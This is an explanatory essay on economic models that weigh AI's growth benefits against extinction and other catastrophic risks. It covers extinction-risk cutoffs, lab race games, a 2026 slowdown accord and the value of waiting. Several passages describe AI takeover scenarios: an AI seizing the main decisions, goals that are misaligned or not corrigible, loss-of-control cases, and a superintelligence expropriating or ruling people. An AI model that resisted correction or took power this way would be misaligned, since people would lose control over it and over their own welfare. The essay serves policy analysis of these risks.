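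A small group could also take power much faster. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and they can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs and obeyed only their owner would remove that check. Making AI do what its operators want, which is the aim of much safety research, would not prevent such a coup and could make it easier. The regime might also last longer than earlier tyrannies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst societies have depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

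*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone is neither a catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. For example, a company can dominate the AI market without becoming a dictatorship. Anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. A growth-versus-extinction model should therefore use the probability that all of these steps occur, which is lower than the probability that AI concentrates power.

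### Futures that fall short

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that even a future without tyranny or disempowerment could lose most of its potential value. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series from the research organization Forethought, treats the expected value of the future as roughly Surviving (S) × Flourishing (F). Surviving is the probability of avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

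MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, which are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the inputs, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, gives a range from 1.9 to 9,801.

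A low F does not by itself change Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent. If surviving futures are worth only a tenth of what they could be, with or without AI, both sides of the comparison shrink in proportion. But the cutoff is very sensitive to any effect AI has on F. In the reference case, AI raises welfare by only 5.1 percent, from 325 to 341.7. Lowering F from 10 to 9.5 percent would cancel that gain.

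Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for such a low F in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace, and argue that it could still miss most of the value that was possible. It might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay small when it could have filled a galaxy with good lives. They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors. Ten factors at 80 percent each would give a product of about 11 percent.

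Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is as good as a coin flip between the best one and extinction. On their view, people should therefore give up many seemingly wonderful futures, even guaranteed ones, for a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and few people would take that gamble. The reference case makes nearly the opposite assumption, since the average American in it already has 86 percent of the utility that money can provide. Someone who finds the common-sense utopia good enough has little reason to adopt an F of 10 percent.

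The series mostly sets aside futures that are worse than nothing, and the supplement assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, preventing extinction would make the expected future worse.

### A third outcome in the reference case

The reference case shows how much a bad surviving future can matter. Suppose that, if humanity survives, AI brings the usual prosperity with probability 1 − p and a bad future with probability p. Let the bad future be worth half of the 325 that people can expect without AI, or 162.5. This is about as good as living on $10,700 a year forever, roughly a quarter of today's American average. The planner is indifferent when

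(1 − δ) × [(1 − p) × 341.7 + p × 162.5] = 325.

If p is 5 percent, the bracket is 324.6 + 8.1 = 332.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/332.7, or 2.3 percent, less than half of the original 4.9 percent. If p is 10 percent, the bracket is 307.5 + 16.3 = 323.8, which is below 325, so the planner should refuse the AI even if it carries no risk of extinction. The gain disappears once p reaches 9.3 percent.

The result also depends on how bad the bad future is.

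| The bad surviving future | Its welfare | Extinction cutoff if its chance is 5% | Chance at which no extinction risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption stays at today's level | 300 | 4.3% | 40% |
| Half as good as the future without AI | 162.5 | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| As bad as extinction | 0 | none acceptable | 4.9% |
| As bad as the future without AI is good | −325 | none acceptable | 2.5% |

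These small probabilities matter because prosperity adds little welfare in the reference case. When AI also halves mortality, welfare in the good outcome is 458, so the planner has much more to gain. A 10 percent chance of the half-as-good future then lowers the cutoff only from 29 to 24 percent. Omitting bad futures that humanity survives is therefore a serious flaw in the case for taking risks for faster growth, but a much smaller one in the case for taking them for much longer lives.

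Disasters that most people survive have a smaller effect. A 5 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity lowers the cutoff from 4.9 to 4.4 percent, if the survivors go on to prosper. But such disasters may be more likely than extinction. The AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply that catastrophes short of extinction are three times as likely as extinction. If each such catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the cutoff falls to about 3.8 percent.

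Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for their Loss of Control Playbook and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. They could estimate the cost of only 12, including blackouts, engineered pandemics, a major war and human extinction. The estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and the highest is slightly below Posner's figure for extinction. All 12 are well above $1.4 billion, the threshold they use for a national-level event, which is adjusted for inflation from a US government risk assessment.

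At these prices, extinction dominates the expected losses. A 1 percent chance of losing $550 trillion is an expected loss of $5.5 trillion, as much as about 180 disasters of $30 billion each. This partly reflects which outcomes are easy to price. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, and Stix and colleagues suggest that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so simple to calculate. They left out disempowerment because it was too uncertain. They also use a single dollar estimate for both how severe a disaster is and how hard it is to stop, although persistence is most of the problem with a lasting tyranny. A short, terrible event and a milder one that goes on for decades can therefore receive the same estimate.

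### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner go further than Jones by laying out a tree with four branching points. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is a probability p₄ that it is not "corrigible", meaning that it can't adjust them properly as circumstances change. The probability of doom is

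p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If a takeover has happened and p₃ and p₄ are both 30 percent, the chance of doom is 30 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 70, or 51 percent. The tree also has three good endings: ordinary growth without transformative AI, somewhat faster growth with transformative AI under human control, and explosive growth after a benevolent AI takeover.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways AI could lead to doom. Its goals might not include human welfare. It might pursue too narrow an idea of human welfare, for example one that omits fresh water, or one so broad that it includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. It might let the side effects of growth build up until they kill everyone. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

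The tree adds time to the model by allowing doom to come long after the takeover. It adds less variety in outcomes than it seems to, because Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom and give every path to doom a value of zero once doom occurs. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, but they acknowledge that an AI with broadly good goals could still produce a dystopia for many people. An AI that maximized total welfare might fill the world with lives barely worth living, and one that maximized average welfare might keep the population small, even by killing people.

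The March 2025 working paper reports results for γ = 2, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year under AI. In this case, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most about 1 in 100,000. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction comes at least 379 years after the takeover. With log utility, the tolerable immediate risk rises to 45 percent.

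The 1-in-100,000 figure depends on an implausible assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, C, as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life in their model is no better than death. With γ at 2, yearly utility is 1 − 1/C, so a year of life is worth C − 1 years of consumption. Their results fit a starting C of about 47,000, which looks like an annual income in dollars and would put subsistence at one dollar a year. A year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If C starts at 7, which matches Jones's value, the tolerable risk rises to 7.8 percent and the 379 years become 85.

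Another result contradicts the rest. According to the working paper, a planner who faces a 30 percent risk of immediate extinction and a 30 percent risk of later extinction should still accept the AI if the later danger is at least 1,785 years away. But the immediate risk alone is thousands of times the tolerable level, so the planner should refuse no matter how distant the later danger is.

The results for log utility hold up better, because the log of 47,000 is only 10.8. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would still give up 80 percent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. People in this scenario become 30 percent richer every year, so giving up 87.5 percent of consumption forever is equivalent to postponing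 the boom by about seven years. Growiec and Prettner revised the paper in April 2026 and still conclude that the world does too little AI safety research. The log-utility results support that conclusion without relying on the 1-in-100,000 figure.

### Whether a misaligned AI would spare people

Growiec and Prettner assume that a misaligned AI leads to extinction. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether such an AI would have reasons to keep people alive. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people own, which it can either buy or steal.

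If people can punish theft, the AI trades. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI steals less to avoid driving them away. If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because ruined people would produce little for it to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay for goods in advance, since people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. People are worse off at each step, and Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is shortsighted.

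The argument holds only while people produce something the AI can't get more easily without them. Kulveit and colleagues also observe that the powerful treat people better when they need them, but are much gloomier because they expect that need to disappear. If robots can mine the zinc and the AI wants the land people live on, being patient gives it no reason to spare them. Thompson's reasoning fits an early period, when AI still depends on human work, better than the fully automated economy that Growiec and Prettner describe.

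His scenarios also show that a two-outcome model leaves out most of the conditions in which people might survive. In the reference case, a superintelligence could rule people forever and take two-thirds of everything they produce, and their welfare in the model would still be 325, the same as that of free people with ordinary growth and no AI, as long as their production grew at 10 percent a year. Their consumption would fall to about $13,000 a year and return to today's level after 11 years.

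### What more outcomes would do to the cutoff

Modelers can reply that they can add outcomes, as Growiec and Prettner have done. The planner's rule stays the same, and the three-outcome example needs only one more line of arithmetic. Critics answer that every added outcome requires another probability that nobody can measure and another value that people dispute. There are no past AI tyrannies from which to estimate a probability, and people who agree about the facts may disagree about whether a comfortable life without freedom is worth half as much as a free one or nearly as much.

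The critics are right about the difficulty, but leaving an outcome out of a model amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Modelers can also avoid choosing p by solving for the value at which the decision changes, as Jones does with extinction. Someone who thinks AI has more than a 9.3 percent chance of leading to the half-as-good future can reject the gamble for faster growth without estimating δ. This works best when people broadly agree on how bad the outcome is, because the critical probability ranges from 2.5 to 40 percent across the bad futures in the table.

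The probabilities also depend on each other, which is a harder problem. Forethought's supplement gives an example with two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. The average F is 10 percent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is almost certainly the badly run one, and the expected F is only 1.9 percent. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the average suggests. A modeler who adds outcomes one by one, each with an independent probability, would miss this.

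Adding outcomes doesn't always make the planner more cautious, because the model also omits outcomes from the path without AI. In the reference case, that path carries no risk of tyranny, war or extinction. If the half-as-good future has a 5 percent chance with or without AI, the cutoff is 4.8 percent, almost the same as in the original model. If AI lowers the chance of that future from 10 to 5 percent, the cutoff rises to 7.2 percent. Growiec and Prettner note that AI might reduce other extinction risks by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, though it might also increase them by designing pathogens.

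Supporters of AI can also use MacAskill's numbers. If AI raised F from 10 to 12.5 percent, a planner who cared only about the long-run value of the future would accept a 20 percent risk of extinction in exchange for that increase.

In the reference case, however, leaving out other economic outcomes mostly favors going ahead. Even infinite wealth could add only 8.3 to welfare with a successful AI, while a bad future could subtract hundreds. Longer lives are the main good outcome that could offset this. A 10 percent chance that AI also halves mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 8 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance of the half-as-good future lowers the cutoff to 3.1 percent.

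## One planner or many competing developers

Even with a complete list of outcomes, Jones's model would have only one decision-maker, a planner who counts everyone's death as a loss and can leave the AI switched off. A real developer would keep much of the reward for building the AI first, while most of the people it endangers have no say in its decisions. The developer also cannot make its rivals stop.

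The modelers acknowledge that no single planner controls AI development. In the 2023 paper, Jones says he offers no sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, "even setting aside the important issue of how that could be achieved". In the 2025 paper on safety spending, he writes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning large effects on people who take no part in the decision. He calls the outcome without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that another arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post that extends Jones's work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom admits that he treated the launch date "as if the world had a knob for different dates", when nobody has full control over it.

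The equations include none of these caveats. A planner can use the 4.9 percent cutoff to decide when to launch, but whether it also applies to competing developers is a separate question.

### Two labs

Suppose that two labs, each acting for half of humanity, could launch an AI. One launch carries an 8 percent risk of extinction. Two launches carry a combined risk of 10 percent, because the systems are similar and share most of their dangers. People gain only from their own lab's AI. As in the reference case, if humanity survives, their welfare is 341.7 if their lab launches and 325 if it holds back. Launching is therefore worth a risk of up to 4.9 percent to each lab. The table gives the expected welfare of the people one lab acts for.

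| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 325 | 299 |
| Lab launches | 314.3 | 307.5 |

A planner in charge of both labs would launch nothing, because even one launch carries an 8 percent risk, well above the 4.9 percent at which launching stops being worthwhile. A single lab's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival holds back, launching lowers the lab's expected welfare from 325 to 314.3, so it holds back too. If the rival launches, the lab faces the 8 percent risk whatever it does. Launching as well lowers the chance of survival only from 92 to 90 percent, a relative loss of 2.2 percent, and the lab gains more than that, so it launches.

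Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both labs prefer mutual restraint and neither has a reason to break it, but both can still launch if each expects the other to. With these numbers, a lab should launch if it thinks its rival is more than 56 percent likely to do so.

A larger private prize makes the problem harder. If each lab considers launching worth a 9 percent risk, it would launch even if certain that its rival would hold back. Both therefore launch and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance does not solve it. The labs would need an agreement with penalties.

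| Extinction risk that launching is worth to each lab | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2% | Neither launches, whatever the other does |
| 2.2% to 8% | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 8% to 10% | Both launch, though both would prefer that neither did |
| Above 10% | Both launch, and both prefer this to neither launching |

In the reference case, money alone could not create a prisoner's dilemma between these labs. An average American would accept at most a 7.1 percent risk in exchange for infinite consumption, and someone who is already rich would accept less. People could accept more than 8 percent for a much longer life or for power. A company that maximizes expected profit might also accept more, because profit has no upper limit. But if developers value consumption the way Jones's planner does, they face an assurance problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's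 dilemma.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e measures the teams' enmity.

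If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and with μ and e both at 1, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and enmity (e) is 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

An enmity of 1 means that a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe when the disaster is human extinction. In the reference case, survivors whose lab loses the race have a welfare of 325 instead of 341.7, which is an enmity of 0.049. At that level, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's would take full precautions unless μ were below about 0.1, meaning that cutting corners mattered far more than skill. A dangerous race therefore requires developers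 who care about winning for reasons other than consumption, or who are much less averse to risk than the planner.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The results depend on how the effective hazard, a summary of how dangerous racing is, compares with two thresholds:

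- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety, are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

The middle range is the assurance problem again. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1. When the firms start even, pacing together is worth 16 percent more to each than racing, but a firm whose rival always races does best by racing too.

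Fudenberg and Koh's model weighs the danger only against firms' profits and leaves out everything else a disaster would destroy. Firms in the model could therefore race despite a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about these wider losses.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether information makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that it does. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows its own capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy adds to the danger, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so teams can use what they know only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and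 Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to start racing. AI companies compete for years and can change course, so the second model is the better guide on this point. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track what companies have built but not yet released.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their AI systems more capable.

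| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Each lab compares what it gains from arriving a month earlier with the danger that its own speed adds. The common rule accepts another month of delay if this lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, enough to make up for one month's discounting. A racing lab requires an 8.3 percent reduction. It counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent, and its fear of losing the prize accounts for the rest of the increase. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four.

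These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the importance of arriving first so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that the prize makes real labs hurry. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, as many expert estimates of extinction risk are, no prize makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

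Gan's common rule also differs from Jones's planner in that it maximizes only the labs' joint payoff. In this model, even a cartel of purely selfish companies would therefore slow down a great deal, but only because delay gives safety research time to work.

Other recent models make different assumptions about who faces the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests how language models behave in such races, using a game in which a company moves forward 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 steps if it doesn't. Every unsafe round adds to the risk of a setback, but only the winner faces that risk, so the game describes a failed product better than it describes extinction.

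*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a shared danger, but it assumes that the two players are identical and that neither can change the rate of safety learning. According to its discussion of limitations, players who invest different amounts in safety would pose different risks. That could give the more careful player a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer's own AI carries a 4 percent risk, its rival's carries 8 percent, and whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. If the rival would more likely than not launch when given the chance, the developer reduces the danger by launching first, even if AI brings no benefits. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rival can make this argument.

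### Who receives the gains

Jones's model has a representative person as well as a single decision-maker. It calculates the utility of average consumption and multiplies by the population, so when the average grows at 10 percent a year, everyone's consumption does too. But AI could raise the average without helping most people. Suppose a tenth of humanity receives all the gains and everyone else continues with 2 percent growth. Even if that tenth became infinitely rich, average welfare would be only 0.9 × 325 + 0.1 × 350 = 327.5, and the cutoff would fall from 4.9 to 0.8 percent. The other nine-tenths would face the danger without benefiting, so their own cutoff would be zero.

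A government could redistribute the gains. If taxes on the richest tenth raised everyone else's growth from 2 to 4 percent, the cutoff would be 3 percent. Modelers can easily account for how the gains are distributed by averaging people's utilities instead of taking the utility of average consumption. It is much harder to forecast who will own the AI and how much governments will tax it, which this approach requires.

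Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he leaves these questions out of the paper. In a race, how the gains are divided also affects whether anyone launches. The two labs above race only because each gets nothing from the other's success. If a rival's AI gave a lab's own people growth of at least 4.3 percent a year, against 10 percent from their own AI, the lab would do better to hold back whatever the rival did. If humanity survived, its people's welfare would then be at least 334.2, and 92 percent of that is 307.5, as much as they would get from joining the race. A credible promise to share less than half of the extra growth would be enough to remove the reason to race.

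### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents. Such statements are consistent with either an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both cases every company would like its rivals to slow down.

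A company that stopped on its own would give better evidence, but a short pause would still be weak evidence. If a lab halted training for two weeks after its own safeguards failed, that would show that competition does not always force a developer to carry on, but not what the lab would do if safety required a year's delay. A lab would lose little ground in two weeks, even in a close race. Bostrom thinks one of the safer kinds of pause is for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take precautions, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so such a pause would have to be short.

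Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. In the model, raising every lab's spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. With the same spending and a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4 percent.

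In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's discoveries would make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would have to take into account all the danger it added. In practice, however, labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

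A common rule on speed would need a way to check that everyone keeps to it. Gan points out that a lab would still improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 people asked the US government to back international work on the technical means of pacing AI. An agreement on speed would also raise antitrust questions, as the accord's plan for rivals to meet regularly and set safety standards may already do.

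A social planner has none of these problems, because the planner controls every lab and doesn't need to check on them. If competing labs agreed to cap their models' scores on a capability test, a lab that could make its models more capable without raising the score would have the same advantage as a firm that hides its progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Its rivals would then have less reason to keep to the cap. An agreed measure that labs cannot easily game would do much to solve an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would also need penalties.

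### The planner as a benchmark

Economists can defend the planner as a standard of comparison, because measuring the harm done by a race requires knowing what would happen if developers coordinated. In the two-lab example, welfare is 325 with coordination and 307.5 with racing, a loss as bad as a 5.4 percent chance of extinction with nothing in return. Jones relies on this kind of comparison when he calls the present outcome inefficient and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The defense is sound, but it also implies that a planner's cutoff can be acted on only by someone able to bind all the developers, such as a group of governments negotiating a treaty.

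A lab that cannot coordinate with its rivals should compare its cutoff with the risk that its own launch would add, not with the total risk. Even a lab that cares equally about everyone may then reject the planner's advice to launch nothing. If the rival is certain to launch, the answer depends on who benefits from the first AI. If people gain only from their own lab's AI, a second launch raises average welfare across both halves of humanity from 306.7 to 307.5, so the second lab should launch, though the gain is small. If everyone would benefit from the first AI anyway, a second launch only adds danger and lowers average welfare from 314.3 to 307.5, so the second lab should follow the planner's advice.

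This calculation is easy to abuse. A lab that counts only the risk it adds takes its rival's launch as given, and the rival can do the same. Each then justifies its launch by citing an added risk of about 2 percent, while together they impose a 10 percent risk on everyone. A lab that announces its rivals will launch anyway also gives them a reason to think it will launch too. This may push their estimates of that chance past 56 percent, the point at which they stop holding back.

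Restraint by one lab can also achieve more than this reasoning suggests. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is a large reduction for one company acting alone, though only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

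## What models leave out when they ignore learning and delay

Jones's planner can't slow down, see what happens and speed up again, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's race can. Jones calls his first model "essentially static", since everything in it happens at once, and his cutoff model allows only one final yes or no. Neither model lets the planner wait and decide later, which is what people who call for a pause want.

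Jones acknowledges that waiting might make the AI safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile even if the danger never changes, as long as people use the time to find out how large it is.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on unspoiled land and showed that a choice nobody can undo has a hidden disadvantage. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't undo the flooding. If the government will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra advantage, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry pointed out that a planner who replaces an uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

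Jones's planner compares the average extinction risk with a cutoff. This is correct if the choice is now or never, but it can mislead a planner who can wait.

Suppose the AI in the reference case is either perfectly safe or carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the planner puts the chance that it is dangerous at 40 percent. The average risk is 4 percent, which is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, so launching is the better choice in the static model. Now suppose the planner can learn which kind it is before deciding. If the AI is safe, the planner launches it and welfare is 341.7. If it is dangerous, the planner leaves it switched off and welfare is 325, the level ordinary growth provides. Expected welfare before the planner learns the answer is 0.6 × 341.7 + 0.4 × 325 = 335.

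| Choice | Expected welfare | Relative to never launching |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 325 | 1 |
| Launch now | 328 | 1.009 |
| Learn the truth at once, then decide | 335 | 1.031 |
| Learn the truth after 10 years, then decide | 331.7 | 1.021 |
| Learn the truth after 30 years, then decide | 328 | 1.009 |

Knowing the truth is worth 7 units, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces welfare by more than about 2 percent. Delay does little harm in the reference case, where a wait of T years multiplies the gain from a safe AI by exp(−0.04T), partly because of discounting and partly because people are getting richer anyway and have less to gain. The planner could wait up to 30 years to learn the truth and still do better than by launching today. If the truth might emerge in any year, waiting is better than launching now as long as the chance of learning it each year is above about 1.7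 percent.

The example favors waiting because it assumes a perfect answer, which no safety test gives. Suppose the only test is one that a dangerous AI fails 10 percent of the time and a safe one always passes. The planner would still launch after a pass, and the test would be worth 0.7 units, a tenth of the value of knowing for certain whether the AI is dangerous.

The example also assumes that AI's only benefit is money. If AI also halves mortality, welfare after a successful launch is 458, and a 10 percent risk reduces this to 412, still far above 325. The planner would launch the AI even after learning that it was the dangerous kind, so the information has no value, and each year of delay reduces welfare by about 0.6 percent. Learning matters again only if the bad news could be much worse. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is 40 percent, the average risk is still 4 percent,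 but waiting to learn the true risk is worthwhile for just under two years. The objection about learning is therefore very strong when the only expected benefit is faster growth, but fairly weak when AI would also lengthen lives.

### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

Economists have built models in which society learns about AI's harms over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might also cause damage through misuse. They find that gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. In Jones's cutoff model, by contrast, faster growth always raises the risk the planner will accept.

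Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the race model) shows how much depends on that assumption. He compares this "lab learning" with learning by doing, where harms come to light only if people use the AI. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to come to light before the second.

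Suppose using the AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, the damage is 2 if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt the AI if the chance of harm is below 50 percent. If use reveals the harm and society can then withdraw the AI, the planner should adopt it fully at any chance up to 66 percent, since a bad first period is a price worth paying for the knowledge. If society can't withdraw it, full adoption makes sense only below 34 percent. (The January 2024 draft prints the formula behind the 66 percent with a wrong sign.)

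Learning by doing is therefore a reason to move faster when mistakes are reversible. When they aren't, it makes an optimistic planner more careful, but it may still lead a mildly pessimistic one to try the AI on a small scale. If learning happens in the lab instead, using the AI teaches nothing extra, so gaining information is never a reason to hurry.

Gans's argument concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which grow with use and leave a regulator in place to respond. It doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. People would also learn very little about the risk from surviving a year, since the chance of survival is 99 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent and 98 percent if it is 2 percent. They can still learn by using weaker systems, which is a good reason not to delay all AI equally. How much they learn depends on whether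 those systems fail in the same ways as the one that could kill everyone.

### Finding the best launch date

Other models ask when to launch, on the assumption that safety work steadily reduces the danger. The simplest is Damon Binder's from 2021, which Bostrom summarizes in a note. Until superintelligence arrives, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, h. The risk of the launch itself, p, falls at a rate s. The planner wants humanity to survive both dangers, and should launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as another year of other dangers would lower the chance of getting that far. In symbols, s × p/(1 − p) = h, so that

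p = h / (h + s).

If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, the planner should launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, that takes 29 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses nearly the same mathematics but counts only people now alive, so the danger of waiting is that they die of ordinary causes. With 40 years of life left on average, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the rate of extinction in the example above. The planner should therefore launch once the risk of launching has fallen to about 19 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes eight months instead of 29 years, almost entirely because of the change in whom the planner counts.

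These are some of the delays in Bostrom's basic model:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

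(The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

Delays are longest when the risk starts high and safety work is fairly slow. Very fast safety work is soon finished, while waiting achieves little if the work is very slow. The results also depend on ethical assumptions. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, but the delay disappears if life after the launch is also twice as good.

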